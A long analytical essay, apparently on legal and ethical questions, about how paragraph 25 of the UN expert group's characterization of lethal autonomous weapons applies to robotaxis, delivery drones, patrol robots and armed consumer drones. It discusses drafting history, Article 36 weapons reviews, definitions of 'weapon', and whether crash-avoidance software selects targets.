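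His more serious argument was that the 88-millimetre gun was built to shoot down aircraft but turned out to be extremely effective against tanks. He added that intentions are not always clear. The example shows that a purpose can change, which is a good reason not to rely on the original design. But the gun was a weapon in both uses, so the example does not show that a test of purpose would fail to separate guns from cars.

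The afternoon draft then dropped "can", almost by accident, because In den Bosch had replaced "functionally integrated" with components that "operate together to identify" a target. Ireland noticed that "to" might imply an intended purpose. Russia, Britain, Pakistan and the United States all asked for "can" back. India had liked the new wording for the same reason Ireland disliked it, which was that it lay somewhere between "can" and "designed to".

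Three days later, on 3 September, In den Bosch introduced a revised report and asked delegates to leave paragraph 25 alone for the moment because it might still change, according to the United Nations (2026) meeting transcript.

On 4 September he put the resulting text on the screen and recorded his understanding that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. On that reading, what a system was built for or mainly does does not affect whether it fits the characterization. Delegations had proposed wording based on design or main function, but the group had not taken it up.

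The chair's statement is an oral account of an agreement, and some of the governments concerned may remember the agreement differently. But he made it in a formal session before the adoption, with the text in front of everyone, and then invited comments. Only Turkey spoke before he suspended the meeting. It discussed other matters and added that it regarded paragraph 25 as descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings. China said nothing, although the chair had just described its proposal as not adopted. A government that later wanted to read a purpose test into the paragraph would have to explain that silence.

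### What "lethal" adds

The dispute over lethality was longer and more heated. "Lethal" is in the name of the talks and in the group's mandate, so Russia considered a text without it to be outside the mandate. Panama, Austria and others answered that international humanitarian law has no concept of lethality. It protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their property.

The drafts kept "lethal" in the name and added subparagraph B. Under B, a system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system even if someone can use it without killing anyone, for instance to destroy an empty vehicle or injure a person. Russia considered this insufficient and asked for the words "causing death to a person" in the opening sentence. The United States, India and South Korea preferred "with lethal force".

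Panama's delegate asked whether an autonomous weapon would still count if it took off a civilian's limb but left the civilian alive. Switzerland suggested the wording "with force", and Brazil suggested "with physical force". In den Bosch told Panama that he needed "lethal force" to get a consensus. He took his explanation of the term from criminal law, where it covers force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death or serious injury.

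Russia then proposed "lethal consequences" instead. In den Bosch resisted because nobody knows the consequences until the weapon has been used. Pakistan also worried that if lethality depended on the outcome, no one could tell whether a machine was a LAWS until it had fired.

Yet the adopted phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life", refers to an outcome. It can describe an unused weapon only if "capable of" applies to that phrase too, and In den Bosch recorded this reading on 4 September. On his reading, a machine that could kill someone qualifies before anyone has used it, and under subparagraph B it still qualifies when its user intends only to wreck a lorry.

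It is less clear whether the text covers devices that injure people but rarely or never kill them. Australia understood the proposed words "with lethal force" to mean that the weapon must be capable of lethal force. It read B as preserving coverage only for lethal weapons used in a non-lethal way. When Senegal asked whether systems without lethal force would be excluded, In den Bosch pointed to B and suggested that they would be covered. His statement on 4 September fits Australia's view better, because he spoke of systems "with the mentioned capability" and the capability mentioned is causing death. The sentence doesn't specify how likely the death must be.

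### Which components belong to the system

Sari's main objection is to the phrase "operating together". EJIL: Talk! compares it with "functionally integrated", the wording in older drafts, using the example of a military weather station. The station may supply a missile battery with useful data, but the battery can fire without it. In Sari's view, "functionally integrated" covered only components necessary to the weapon's operation, which excluded the station. Under the new wording, the station might count as part of the system because it could be said to operate together with the battery.

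This is harder with modern armed forces, which connect many sensors, programs and weapons in a network. One drone may spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and whichever launcher is nearest may fire. The next attack may use different parts. Sari concludes that the combination of parts forming an autonomous weapon system is not fixed and may be impossible to determine in advance.

Sari argues that, read literally, the word "capable" may bring individual parts of a network within the definition because they could contribute to identifying or engaging a target. Things that are not weapons might then need a legal review under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Sari does not know whether the group intended this.

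In den Bosch told the group that the new words meant the same as the old ones, and that he had chosen them because delegations and translators understood "functionally integrated" differently. Some of the debate supports his account. Britain complained that the old term had no agreed definition. The United States wanted it to be clear that the system as a whole, not its individual components, identifies targets. Australia said the text was not meant to capture tools that merely provide information to a LAWS. The United Arab Emirates, however, thought the new wording was perhaps broader and the old wording technically more precise.

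Sari is right that it has become harder to tell where the system ends. His point about individual parts is weaker, because the adopted sentence requires the combination as a whole to be capable of engaging a target. A camera that sends pictures to a weapon can't engage anything by itself, so it is at most one part of a LAWS, and only while it works with the other parts.

This danger to civilian technology differs from the one Lin described. An army might connect a robotaxi company's street maps or camera feeds to its targeting network without changing how the cars behave in a crash. India's delegate raised a related concern on 31 August, saying that the components are not weapons in themselves and have more peaceful applications than military ones. India asked for a paragraph repeating the 2019 guiding principle on peaceful uses. In den Bosch answered that the guiding principles remain valid,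 but that the group was now drafting a different kind of text.

Subparagraph C makes the characterization provisional, without prejudice to future understandings, which leaves room to settle such questions later. The December draft mentioned only the possible exclusion of certain types of systems. By 31 August delegates were discussing a version that also allowed for inclusion. Czechia already had some exclusions in mind, such as air defences that must react to an incoming missile faster than a person can. Subparagraph C would not prevent governments from excluding civilian vehicles by name, or from adding other machines that the characterization does not now cover.

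### Other definitions

The US Department of Defense has defined autonomous weapon systems since 2012 in Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can select and engage targets after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. This definition also depends on what the system can do, but it does not require the weapon to be lethal.

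The directive has a separate, semi-autonomous class for weapons that engage only individual targets or specific target groups chosen by an operator. The exception in subparagraph A makes nearly the same distinction and also uses the word "group". The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so an army's driverless supply lorry is not an autonomous weapon under it, however the lorry handles a crash. The directive applies only to the department's forces and offices.

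In a 2021 position, the ICRC defined autonomous weapon systems more broadly, as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. The definition covers weapons that only injure people or damage things. It also covers very simple weapons such as mines, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

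In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard compared the definitions that states and international organisations use. They found that the definitions emphasise different features, which makes it harder for governments to agree on rules. Their own proposed definition is based on autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and the purpose of use. They describe an autonomous weapon as something deployed to exert physical force on a person or object, and call it lethal if its intended targets are people.

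Taddeo and Blanchard classify a machine by the purpose for which someone deploys it, not the purpose for which it was made. By this test a robotaxi is not a weapon, since a company deploys it to carry passengers, but the consumer drone with explosives is. In den Bosch's gun would therefore pose no difficulty for their definition. The UN group rejected design purpose and primary function as criteria, and the session records of 31 August contain no proposal based on the purpose of deployment.

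### The five machines

The table applies the adopted sentence to the five machines, taking "capable of" as In den Bosch explained it.

| | Contains a weapon | Identifies, selects and engages a target | Could cause loss of life | No human operating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | disputed | disputed | yes | yes |
| Delivery drone choosing a landing spot | disputed | disputed | yes | yes |
| Unarmed patrol robot | no, unless its bulk counts | identifies people but does not engage them | hardly | yes, until it alerts a guard |
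| Patrol robot with an electroshock weapon | yes | yes, if it can fire by itself | disputed | depends on whether a guard must approve each shock |
| Consumer drone with explosives and tracking software | yes | yes | yes | yes, once launched |

The robotaxi meets several of the paragraph's criteria, since its sensors, software and brakes operate together, it can kill, and nobody is driving. It falls outside the definition only if a car is not a weapon, or if choosing what to hit in a crash is not the same as selecting a target. The same applies to the delivery drone. Neither company can rely on having built its machine for transport, because the group declined to make a machine's intended purpose the test.

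The companies also can't rely on their programmers having set the rules in advance, because programming does not take a system out of the characterization. The exception for chosen targets doesn't help them either, because it is written for people "planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack", and a robotaxi has no such people. The mention of an attack does suggest, though, that the drafters had armed conflict in mind. The setting suggests this too. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told the September preparatory meeting that this was a characterization within the framework of the CCW, which deals with armed conflict.

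The unarmed patrol robot is the easiest case because watching a person does not result in loss of life. This is true even if the robot could be said to "engage" the people it watches, given Ireland's observation that some targeting involves no force, as when surveillance equipment follows somebody.

Whether the electroshock robot counts as a LAWS depends on how likely a weapon must be to kill, which is still disputed. Electroshock weapons are meant to disable people and usually do, although some people have died after being shocked. If any real possibility of death is enough, a robot that fires by itself is a LAWS. If the weapon must be likely to kill, the robot probably isn't one. The ICRC's definition would cover it in either case.

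The consumer drone meets every condition in the opening sentence, but whether the exception excludes it depends on how someone uses it. If its owner sends it along a road to attack any pickup truck it finds, the owner has named only a category and the drone picks the truck, so paragraph 25 covers it. If the owner instead marks one particular truck on the screen before launch, a person has determined the specific target and the exception applies, even though the hardware, software and explosives are the same.

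## When a vehicle or drone counts as a weapon

A two-tonne robotaxi travelling at 50 kilometres per hour has about 193,000 joules of kinetic energy, roughly a hundred times as much as a bullet leaving an army rifle. If "weapon" meant anything that can kill a person, every car would be one. Paragraph 25 covers only combinations that include "one or more weapons", a phrase already in the GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, but does not define "weapon". The definition has to come from older law, especially the rules under which armed forces check new equipment.

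### The duty to review new weapons

When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires it to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state may not put the weapon into service if every use would be unlawful, and must restrict how its forces use it if only some uses would be. Unlike most of IHL, this duty also applies in peacetime.

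More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries have a known practice of reviewing weapons. Many reviews are secret, so outsiders rarely learn what a government counts as a weapon. The United States has not joined the protocol. It reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind it without a treaty. Turkey has not joined either. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, its delegate said that each state should conduct the reviews mentioned in the experts' report according to its own obligations.

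The protocol does not define "weapon" either. According to Buchan, lawyers widely accept that a weapon is an instrument that can be used for an attack, which the protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. Buchan counts an instrument as a weapon if it causes physical harm in its "normal or expected use". An ordinary car can kill, but that isn't part of its normal use, so it isn't a weapon by this test.

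The phrase comes from the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, where it has a narrower role. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), written for the ICRC, explains that reviewers need to examine only a weapon's normal or expected use, because people can use almost any weapon unlawfully. Buchan uses this limit on the review as a test of what counts as a weapon. This is reasonable. If a state need not foresee every misuse of a rifle, it should not have to review its lorries because somebody might run people over. But this is an interpretation, and the protocol's text does not state it.

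Lawand otherwise reads the duty very broadly. It covers weapons that only injure people or damage things, weapons that an army buys off the shelf, and existing weapons after a modification that changes their function. Officials who are unsure whether a device is a weapon should ask the reviewing authority.

"Means of warfare" is a wider category than "weapon". Buchan uses it for equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. He includes Lavender, an Israeli program that marks suspected members of armed groups as possible targets for human analysts to check, but not software that maps terrain or helps a military aircraft navigate. By the same distinction, if an army used a robotaxi company's data, camera feeds that help soldiers find targets would be a means of warfare, but street maps that help them find their way would not.

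### Design, intention and use

Governments that review weapons use different working definitions of a weapon, and the differences matter for cars and drones. Lawand's guide collects several of these definitions. Belgium's covers things "designed to put out of combat" people or equipment. Norway's covers things "particularly suited for use in combat". Australia's definition in 2005 covered an instrument of combat "used to destroy, injure, defeat or threaten".

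Under the American Law of War Manual, reviewers consider, among other things, whether a weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) referred a Swedish research institute to the regulations of the separate services for the definition of a weapon. The Army and Navy defined weapons by their intended effect of injuring, destroying or disabling. The Air Force defined them as devices "designed to kill, injure, disable or temporarily incapacitate people", or to have similar effects on property. The Navy and Air Force also excluded the ships and aircraft that carry weapons, so they treated an armed aircraft as a platform carrying weapons.

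Expert manuals have no legal force of their own, but military lawyers consult them. HPCR's *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009), written by experts convened by a Harvard research programme, defines a weapon as a means of warfare that is both "used in combat operations" and "capable of causing" injury, death or damage. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a similar work on cyber operations, covers cyber means of warfare "used, designed, or intended to be used" to cause such harm, so any one of the three is enough. CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, quotes that wording.

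Brown and Metcalf (2014), in *Easier Said than Done*, proposed a much stricter definition. They thought it impractical to treat every cyber technique as a weapon, and reserved the word for objects that were both designed and either developed or obtained for the "primary purpose" of killing, injuring, damaging or destroying.

The table applies these definitions to a lorry that a soldier drives into an enemy checkpoint in wartime, assuming that the Harvard and Tallinn wording can extend to land vehicles.

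| Definition | What it depends on | Is the lorry a weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, US Air Force | design | no |
| Norway | suitability for combat | no, unless someone has modified it |
| Brown and Metcalf's proposal | design and primary purpose | no |
| US Army, US Navy | intended effect | yes, if the driver's intention counts |
| Australia | use as an instrument of combat | yes |
| Harvard air warfare manual | use in combat, and capability | yes |
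| Tallinn Manual 2.0 | use, design or intention | yes |

IHL binds the soldier whichever row applies. Driving a lorry into enemy troops is an act of violence against the adversary, and the duty to spare civilians applies as it does to shooting. The definitions matter more before the attack, when officials decide whether the lorry needs a review.

### A car driven into a crowd

Domestic criminal law defines weapons much more broadly. In England and Wales, the Prevention of Crime Act 1953 defines an offensive weapon as an article made or adapted to injure people, or one that the person carrying it intends to use in that way. The American federal sentencing guidelines count an object that is not ordinarily a weapon as a dangerous weapon if the offender uses it intending to injure someone, and they give a car as an example. A rule like this would clearly cover the 19-tonne lorry that a man drove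 into a crowd in Nice in July 2016, killing 86 people.

Courts can use such a flexible category because they judge one person's conduct with one object. Weapons law usually has to classify a type of equipment before anyone has used it, since reviewers need to know what to review and governments need to know what they may build. One driver's crime does not make every lorry of that model a weapon. If it did, an army would have to review its supply lorries as weapons.

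If an attacker is driving the vehicle, it falls outside paragraph 25 for the additional reason that a human is operating it. A driverless car that somebody else has taken over is a harder case.

### A hijacked robotaxi

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee through its internet connection, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A hijacker who steered a robotaxi into a crowd this way would be operating it much as the driver in Nice operated his truck, but from a distance. If the hijacker instead disconnected after installing software that made the car look for groups of people and drive into them, nobody would be operating the car, and it could still cause loss of life.

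This car is a weapon under any definition based on use or intention. It is probably one under the design definitions too, because the hijacker has redesigned the part that controls where it goes, even though the body and motor are unchanged. Buchan's account of modifications supports this view. He holds that a program that defends a state's own network needs a new review if someone changes it to pursue the enemy on the enemy's network, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. His examples concern equipment that armed forces already have, but they show how new software can change a machine's function without changing its hardware.

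Under the Tallinn definition, the hijacker's code could also be a weapon, since someone wrote it to injure people. Biller and Schmitt (2019) disagree in *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods*. They examined what scholars universally accept as weapons or means of warfare, looked for common features, and concluded that code cannot logically be either, although a cyber operation may be a method of warfare. On their view, only the car could be a weapon here.

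The disagreement would matter to an army that developed such code for its own use. Parties to the protocol must review new methods of warfare as well as weapons, but American policy requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the US Air Force had avoided the problem by 2017 because its instruction required legal reviews of "cyber capabilities" as well as weapons. Article 36 binds states, so a private hijacker has no duty under it and would answer to the criminal courts.

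The more sensible reading of "capable of" in paragraph 25 is that it refers to what a system can do with its current software. The chair's explanation of capability did not deal with reprogramming. If the phrase included whatever a machine could do after an attacker rewrote its software, the paragraph might already cover any driverless car that accepts remote updates, even one that nobody has hijacked.

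### Drones, from emergency landing to attack

The delivery drone that picks its own emergency landing site is the easiest of these cases. It hurts people only when a flight goes wrong, and nobody has sent it against an adversary. Under the HPCR manual, it is an unmanned aerial vehicle, a category for aircraft that neither carry a weapon nor can control one. An army's delivery drone is in the same category. But if the army programmed its failing drones to come down on any enemy position within reach, harming the enemy would be part of their expected use, and reviewers would have good reason to treat them as weapons even without explosives on board.

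The consumer drone with added explosives is clearly a weapon by the time it attacks, but it is harder to say when it became one. The definitions imply four different moments.

If an army buys camera drones intending to arm them, that intention is enough to make them weapons under the Tallinn wording, and Lawand's guide covers off-the-shelf purchases. An identical drone bought for wedding photography would not be a weapon. This distinction is tolerable for a duty to review, because the army knows its own plans and should check them early, but it is a poor rule for anyone who has to classify a drone by inspecting it.

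**Modification.** Fitting a drone with a release mechanism and software for attacking moving vehicles leaves physical evidence of a new purpose. Under English law, the drone would count as adapted for use as a weapon. Tracking software alone is much weaker evidence, since many consumer drones already follow people to film them.

Once the owner attaches the explosive charge, the drone carries a weapon under every definition above. Paragraph 25 requires only that the combination include a weapon, so the drone itself need not be one. It can remain a technological component, much as the US Navy treats an aircraft as a platform. The tracking software is then part of the weapon system. The Netherlands and Switzerland, whose paper Buchan quotes, likewise hold that reviewers of a missile must consider a targeting sensor installed in it.

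The HPCR manual's definition of a weapon can't be meant literally, because it would then cover something only when someone uses it in combat. The same manual obliges states to assess weapons before fielding them, and under the literal reading they would have nothing to assess.

A vehicle or drone is best treated as meeting the characterization in paragraph 25 once it is armed, because it can then carry out a lethal attack without further modification, and an inspector can see why. The duty to review has to start earlier, because Article 36 applies from the study stage onwards. An unarmed drone may therefore need a review before it meets the characterization.

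This drone, which a private owner has armed, fits neither HPCR category. An unmanned combat aerial vehicle must be a military aircraft, which armed forces operate and mark as theirs, and the unarmed category excludes anything that carries a weapon. The experts wrote the categories in 2009, when few people outside an army could have built an armed drone.

### Whether the word "weapon" brings purpose back

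Makers of robotaxis and delivery drones have a good argument for staying outside paragraph 25. The paragraph already requires that a system can cause loss of life. If everything that can kill were a weapon, the words "one or more weapons" would add nothing, and lawyers normally avoid readings that leave words without effect. "Weapon" must therefore mean something narrower than a lethal object. Most of the definitions are narrower because they refer to combat, an enemy or an intention to injure, and carrying passengers involves none of these. However the car decides what to hit, the argument is the same. A taxi whose software ranked pedestrians by age would still not be a weapon, although the software would be objectionable, and illegal in Germany.

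But this argument relies on purpose, which is irrelevant under In den Bosch's reading of the paragraph. A thing is usually a weapon, however, because of its designed, intended or actual use, so the group kept a word that is hard to define without purpose. A government could exploit this by denying that its machine contains a weapon.

Defining weapons by capability alone doesn't solve the problem. Boothby (2013), in *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare*, comes close to such a definition with objects that "generate an offensive capability" for use against an enemy. A car fits that description when someone aims it at an enemy. For computer code, Boothby relies on the violent consequences that are "designed or intended" to follow from its use, which makes the definition depend on purpose again.

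The objection is right about the word, but it weakens the text less than it first appears to. The chair was talking about the purpose of the whole system, but the purpose that makes something a weapon can belong to one part of it. If a manufacturer calls an armed drone a surveillance aircraft, the gun bolted underneath is still obviously a weapon. The paragraph can therefore require that one of the parts be a weapon, whatever the maker says the whole machine is for.

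This answer fails for machines that do harm with their own bodies. Some interceptor drones carry no explosive and destroy other drones by ramming them. An army could build a heavy driverless vehicle to run soldiers over and describe it as transport. The vehicle would have no gun, and whether it was a weapon would depend entirely on its purpose.

Reviewers can check the army's word on that. Lawand directs them to doctrine, rules of engagement and operating procedures, which would show what the army planned to do with the vehicle. The vehicle's software would show whether it steers towards people or away from them. This evidence would distinguish the army's vehicle from a robotaxi of the same weight. But reviews are often secret, and another government would probably see neither the doctrine nor the code.

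Drafters could also count a system as a weapon if it is either designed or actually used as one, as the Tallinn experts did. The ICRC (2026) took this approach in a working paper for the final session, recommending a ban on autonomous weapon systems "designed or used to target humans directly". An army could then no longer rely on a false description of its vehicle once the vehicle had attacked someone, but this would not protect the first victims.

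## Whether choosing a collision is selecting a target

Suppose the argument about weapons fails, and lawyers come to accept that a robotaxi is one. Paragraph 25 would still leave the car out unless it can also identify, select and engage a target. Lin's comparison between crash programming and a targeting algorithm bears on exactly this condition. In full, the case for treating the two as equivalent has four steps:

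1. The car classifies the people around it, for instance as pedestrians, cyclists or the occupants of another vehicle.
2. It ranks the available manoeuvres partly by how much harm each would do to those people.
3. When no manoeuvre is harmless, it takes one that it expects to hurt one person rather than another.
4. Choosing whom to hurt is selecting a target, and carrying out the choice is engaging it.

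The first three steps describe fairly well how existing planning software works, such as Geisslinger and colleagues' planner. Step 3 needs a small correction because the software compares chances of harm, and usually nobody gets hurt.

People disagree about the fourth step, which Lin's wording passes over quickly. Stanford CIS's *Your Car May Be Programmed to Kill You*, from Stanford Law School's internet centre, quotes him on pedestrians being struck because a car "was programmed deliberately to target them or put them at greater risk". Putting people at greater risk is different from targeting them. Every cost function puts somebody at greater risk than some other cost function would, but it doesn't necessarily target them.

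Still, the fourth step is plausible as ordinary English. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) describes selecting as choosing between alternatives by some criterion. A robotaxi that uses a cost function to choose between two manoeuvres therefore selects something. It does more selecting than a landmine, which in Sari's account makes no comparative choice and merely reacts to whatever sets it off. It is harder to say whether the person in the path of the chosen manoeuvre is a target.

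### How armed forces select a target

NATO's doctrine, which Sari uses as his model, spreads target selection over many stages. The alliance's political council approves the kinds of target that planners may consider. Analysts look for particular candidates and build a file on each. Others test the intelligence in the file, and validation reviewers decide whether the candidate is a lawful military objective. Commanders then rank the validated targets and approve a final list. Just before firing, the crew must positively identify what is in front of them as the listed target. When a target turns up unexpectedly, soldiers go through a shorter, less formal version of the same checks.

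Existing autonomous weapons perform only the last steps of targeting. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over an area its operators have chosen, searches for radar signals, compares them with a stored library and dives on a match. People have already decided that active enemy radars are lawful targets, compiled the library and set how close a match has to be.

At each stage the candidates are things that the armed force wants to hit. Planners deal with the danger to everyone else in a separate exercise, collateral damage estimation. Sari accepts that this involves real choices, but says they are about the means of the attack and its expected effects, not choices of target.

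An example shows why this matters for the robotaxi. Planners want to destroy an ammunition lorry parked between a farmhouse with two people in it and a workshop with six. A bomb that comes in from the north will throw most of its fragments towards the farmhouse, and one from the south will throw them towards the workshop. The planners classify the people nearby, rank the options by harm and choose the northern approach, which is likely to hurt the people in the farmhouse rather than those in the workshop. The first three steps are therefore true of them. But their target was the lorry throughout, and nobody would put the people in the farmhouse on a target list. The fourth step is therefore false even of people who are unquestionably conducting an attack.

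### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are military. Sari breaks this duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, determining the potential target's legal status, and confirming that this target is the one the weapon will strike.

The last task matters most for autonomous weapons, because the duty applies to a specific person or object, not a category. A general finding that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish whether the vehicle a sensor has detected is a launcher or, in an example from the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), an ice-cream van. States differ on how sure an attacker must be. Norway's manual permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France's requires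 reasonable certainty.

Sari infers that nobody can finish verifying a Harpy's target at launch, because the weapon has not yet found the radar it will hit. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal determinations themselves, which in practice means before they activate the weapon. Sari has the stronger argument on the narrow point of when verification can be finished, because whatever people decide in advance must still be applied to a particular radar, and after launch only the weapon can do that.

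A robotaxi has nothing to which this duty could apply. Its software matches sensor readings to categories, much as a Harpy does, but a Harpy attacks what it matches, while a car that detects a pedestrian normally brakes or steers away. The worst error is therefore a false match for a weapon and a missed match for a car.

If a robotaxi had a duty to verify its targets, it would have to reject nearly all of them, since almost everyone around it is a civilian. The law of war forbids any attack directed at civilians, even an attack on one civilian to spare ten. If hitting someone in an unavoidable crash were an attack on that person, every manoeuvre would be equally forbidden, and the law would give no reason to prefer the least harmful one. Such a useless rule probably belongs to a different kind of case.

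### The object of an attack and the people nearby

The rules on incidental harm fit much better. Article 49 of the protocol defines an attack as violence against the adversary, and Article 51 forbids making civilians the object of one. Article 57 separately requires attackers to take precautions and avoid excessive harm, which protects civilians near a lawful target. If several military objectives offer a similar advantage, attackers must select the one likely to endanger civilians least. The risk to civilians therefore affects the choice, but only military objectives can be chosen. Sari notes that this is the only rule in the protocol that refers to selecting a target.

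Bystanders killed in an attack are not its targets, even if the attackers foresaw the deaths, counted them in advance and were almost certain of them. How likely someone is to be hurt has little to do with whether they are a target. A sniper who takes a shot with a one-in-twenty chance of hitting a soldier has still targeted that soldier. A family living beside a weapons depot is not the target of an air strike on the depot, even if they have almost no chance of surviving it. It would be odd to use a wider meaning of "target" for driverless taxis than for bombers.

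If targets are whatever attackers aim at, an attacker who wants to kill civilians can claim to have aimed at something else. Courts do not simply accept that claim. In 2007, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić over cluster rockets that his forces had fired at Zagreb. There were military targets in the city, but the judges found the rockets too inaccurate to hit them and concluded that Martić had made civilians the object of the attack. A carmaker's assurance that its cars aim at nobody should be treated the same way, and it would not be credible if the cars kept driving into people when an empty lane was available.

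Domestic criminal law can also be stricter than the law of war about foreseen deaths. In England a jury may find that a defendant intended to kill if death was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. That rule might one day matter at an engineer's trial, but it would not make the victim a target under paragraph 25, because English judges developed it to decide when a killing is murder.

### Whether the plan needs the person

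Moral philosophers draw a similar line with the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence in the thirteenth century. According to the doctrine, a harm that would be wrong to cause as an end or as a means can be permissible as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good that is weighty enough. The usual illustration compares a bomber pilot who destroys a munitions factory, knowing that people living nearby will die, with one who kills the same number of people to frighten their government into surrender.

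A rough way to tell the two apart is to imagine the victims absent. If the neighbours had left the night before, the first pilot's plan would work just as well, but the second pilot's would fail.

An ordinary swerve is clearly not the selection of a target. When a robotaxi turns away from five pedestrians towards a lane with one, its plan does not depend on that person being there. The car would score the manoeuvre as better if the lane were empty.

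The case of the cyclist with the helmet looks worse, because something about her makes the car steer towards her. Suppose the car has a 50% chance of hitting whichever of two cyclists it steers towards, and its software rates the severity of a crash at 0.6 for her and 0.9 for the other cyclist, who has no helmet. The expected harm is then 0.30 for her and 0.45 for the other cyclist, so the car steers towards her. If she weren't there, the expected harm in her lane would be zero, and the software would favour that lane even more strongly. Her helmet therefore counts in favour of her lane over the other one, but her presence still counts against it.

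So the software doesn't aim at her, but she is still worse off for taking a precaution, which is Lin's complaint. Suppose a council puts its incinerator beside the healthiest district in town because the residents can tolerate the smoke. The residents could fairly call this unjust without claiming that the council had attacked them.

A car that used a person's body to slow itself down would be different. Suppose its brakes have failed, a wall is ahead, and it steers into a pedestrian to lose some speed. The plan depends on hitting the pedestrian, but the impact would barely slow the car. A 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h that hits a 75 kg person and carries them along is still moving at about 47.6 km/h. A planner that counted only its passenger's risk could in principle choose this path for that small benefit, but any serious penalty for hitting the pedestrian would rule it out.

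The landmine shows that the absence test is too crude. If an army mines a mountain pass to keep the enemy out, its plan works perfectly when no enemy soldier comes, so the test seems to wrongly count harm to a soldier who steps on a mine as a side effect. A guard who shoots an attacker would also have been happier if the attacker had stayed at home. The philosopher Warren Quinn addressed this problem in 1989 by distinguishing harm that makes use of someone from harm that removes someone as an obstacle, and treating both as direct. A second test, whether the plan would still work if the person were present but the force missed, catches both kinds of harm.

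| | If the person were absent | If the person were there but the force missed | The person is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve towards one pedestrian | the plan goes better | the plan goes better | harmed as a side effect |
| Steering towards the helmeted cyclist | the plan goes better | the plan goes better | harmed as a side effect |
| Using a body as a brake | the plan fails | the plan fails | a means |
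| Landmine across a pass | the plan works | the plan fails | what the force is for |

A target is the person or object against which someone directs force, and the car in the third row directs force against the pedestrian. Someone might defend the car by saying that it needs only the impact and not the injury. Philosophers have argued for decades over how close a harm must be to a means before it counts as intended, but that question hardly matters for deciding whether the pedestrian is a target.

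The table also shows the error in the fourth step of the equivalence argument. Paragraph 25 requires a system that selects and also has a target. On Sari's reading, neither a landmine nor an ordinary robotaxi meets both requirements. A landmine is meant to harm the enemy soldiers who tread on it, but it does not select them because it does not compare people. The robotaxi makes elaborate comparisons between people, but it has no target because it is not meant to harm any of them.

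None of this depends on giving software a mind. The intentions belong to whoever designed or deployed the car, and they leave traces that an outsider can look for. Where engineers have written the cost function by hand, an inspector can check whether hitting a person raises the score or lowers it. Where a neural network does the driving, testers can replay a simulated crash with the victim deleted from the street. A car that still takes the same path was not relying on the victim. One that now goes elsewhere needs explaining. (The test only makes sense for paths that end in a collision, since a robotaxi also steers towards a customer waiting at the kerb.)

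Some philosophers, including Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon, have rejected double effect altogether, arguing that a person's intentions do not settle whether an act is permissible. If they are right, a death caused as a side effect may be just as wrong as an intended one. That would be a reason to judge crash programming more harshly, but it would not show that bystanders are targets, because whether someone is a target depends on where the force is directed.

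### The Red Cross wording on persons

The ICRC's proposed wording for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people comes close to describing a car's safety equipment. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) suggests a new paragraph 35 bis. It would prohibit the development and use of LAWS designed or used so as to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and of LAWS "the target profile of which otherwise represents one or more persons".

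The ICRC gives practical reasons for the ban. It has difficulty picturing realistic fighting in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of unlawful killing, because the law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also warns that such weapons could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

On its own, though, the first phrase fits automatic emergency brakes, which respond to the presence or proximity of a pedestrian. It fits some bonnets even better, because a person's contact sets off an explosive. Several carmakers have sold models that detect contact with a pedestrian's legs and fire a small charge to lift the bonnet, so that the person's head lands on something softer than the engine.

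The phrase comes from the law on landmines, where it did not cause this problem. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines defines them as mines designed to be "exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and able to incapacitate, injure or kill. The ICRC's draft replaces "exploded" with "triggered", presumably because an autonomous weapon may fire a gun, and does not specify what the person triggers.

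The word "LAWS" excludes the brakes and the bonnet from the proposed paragraph. The ban applies only to systems that already meet paragraph 25, so there must be a weapon and a target before the question of what triggers the system arises. The term "target profile" also helps somewhat to exclude them. The word "otherwise" implies that a system triggered by a person's presence is one kind of system with a target profile of people, whereas a brake has a description of people to avoid.

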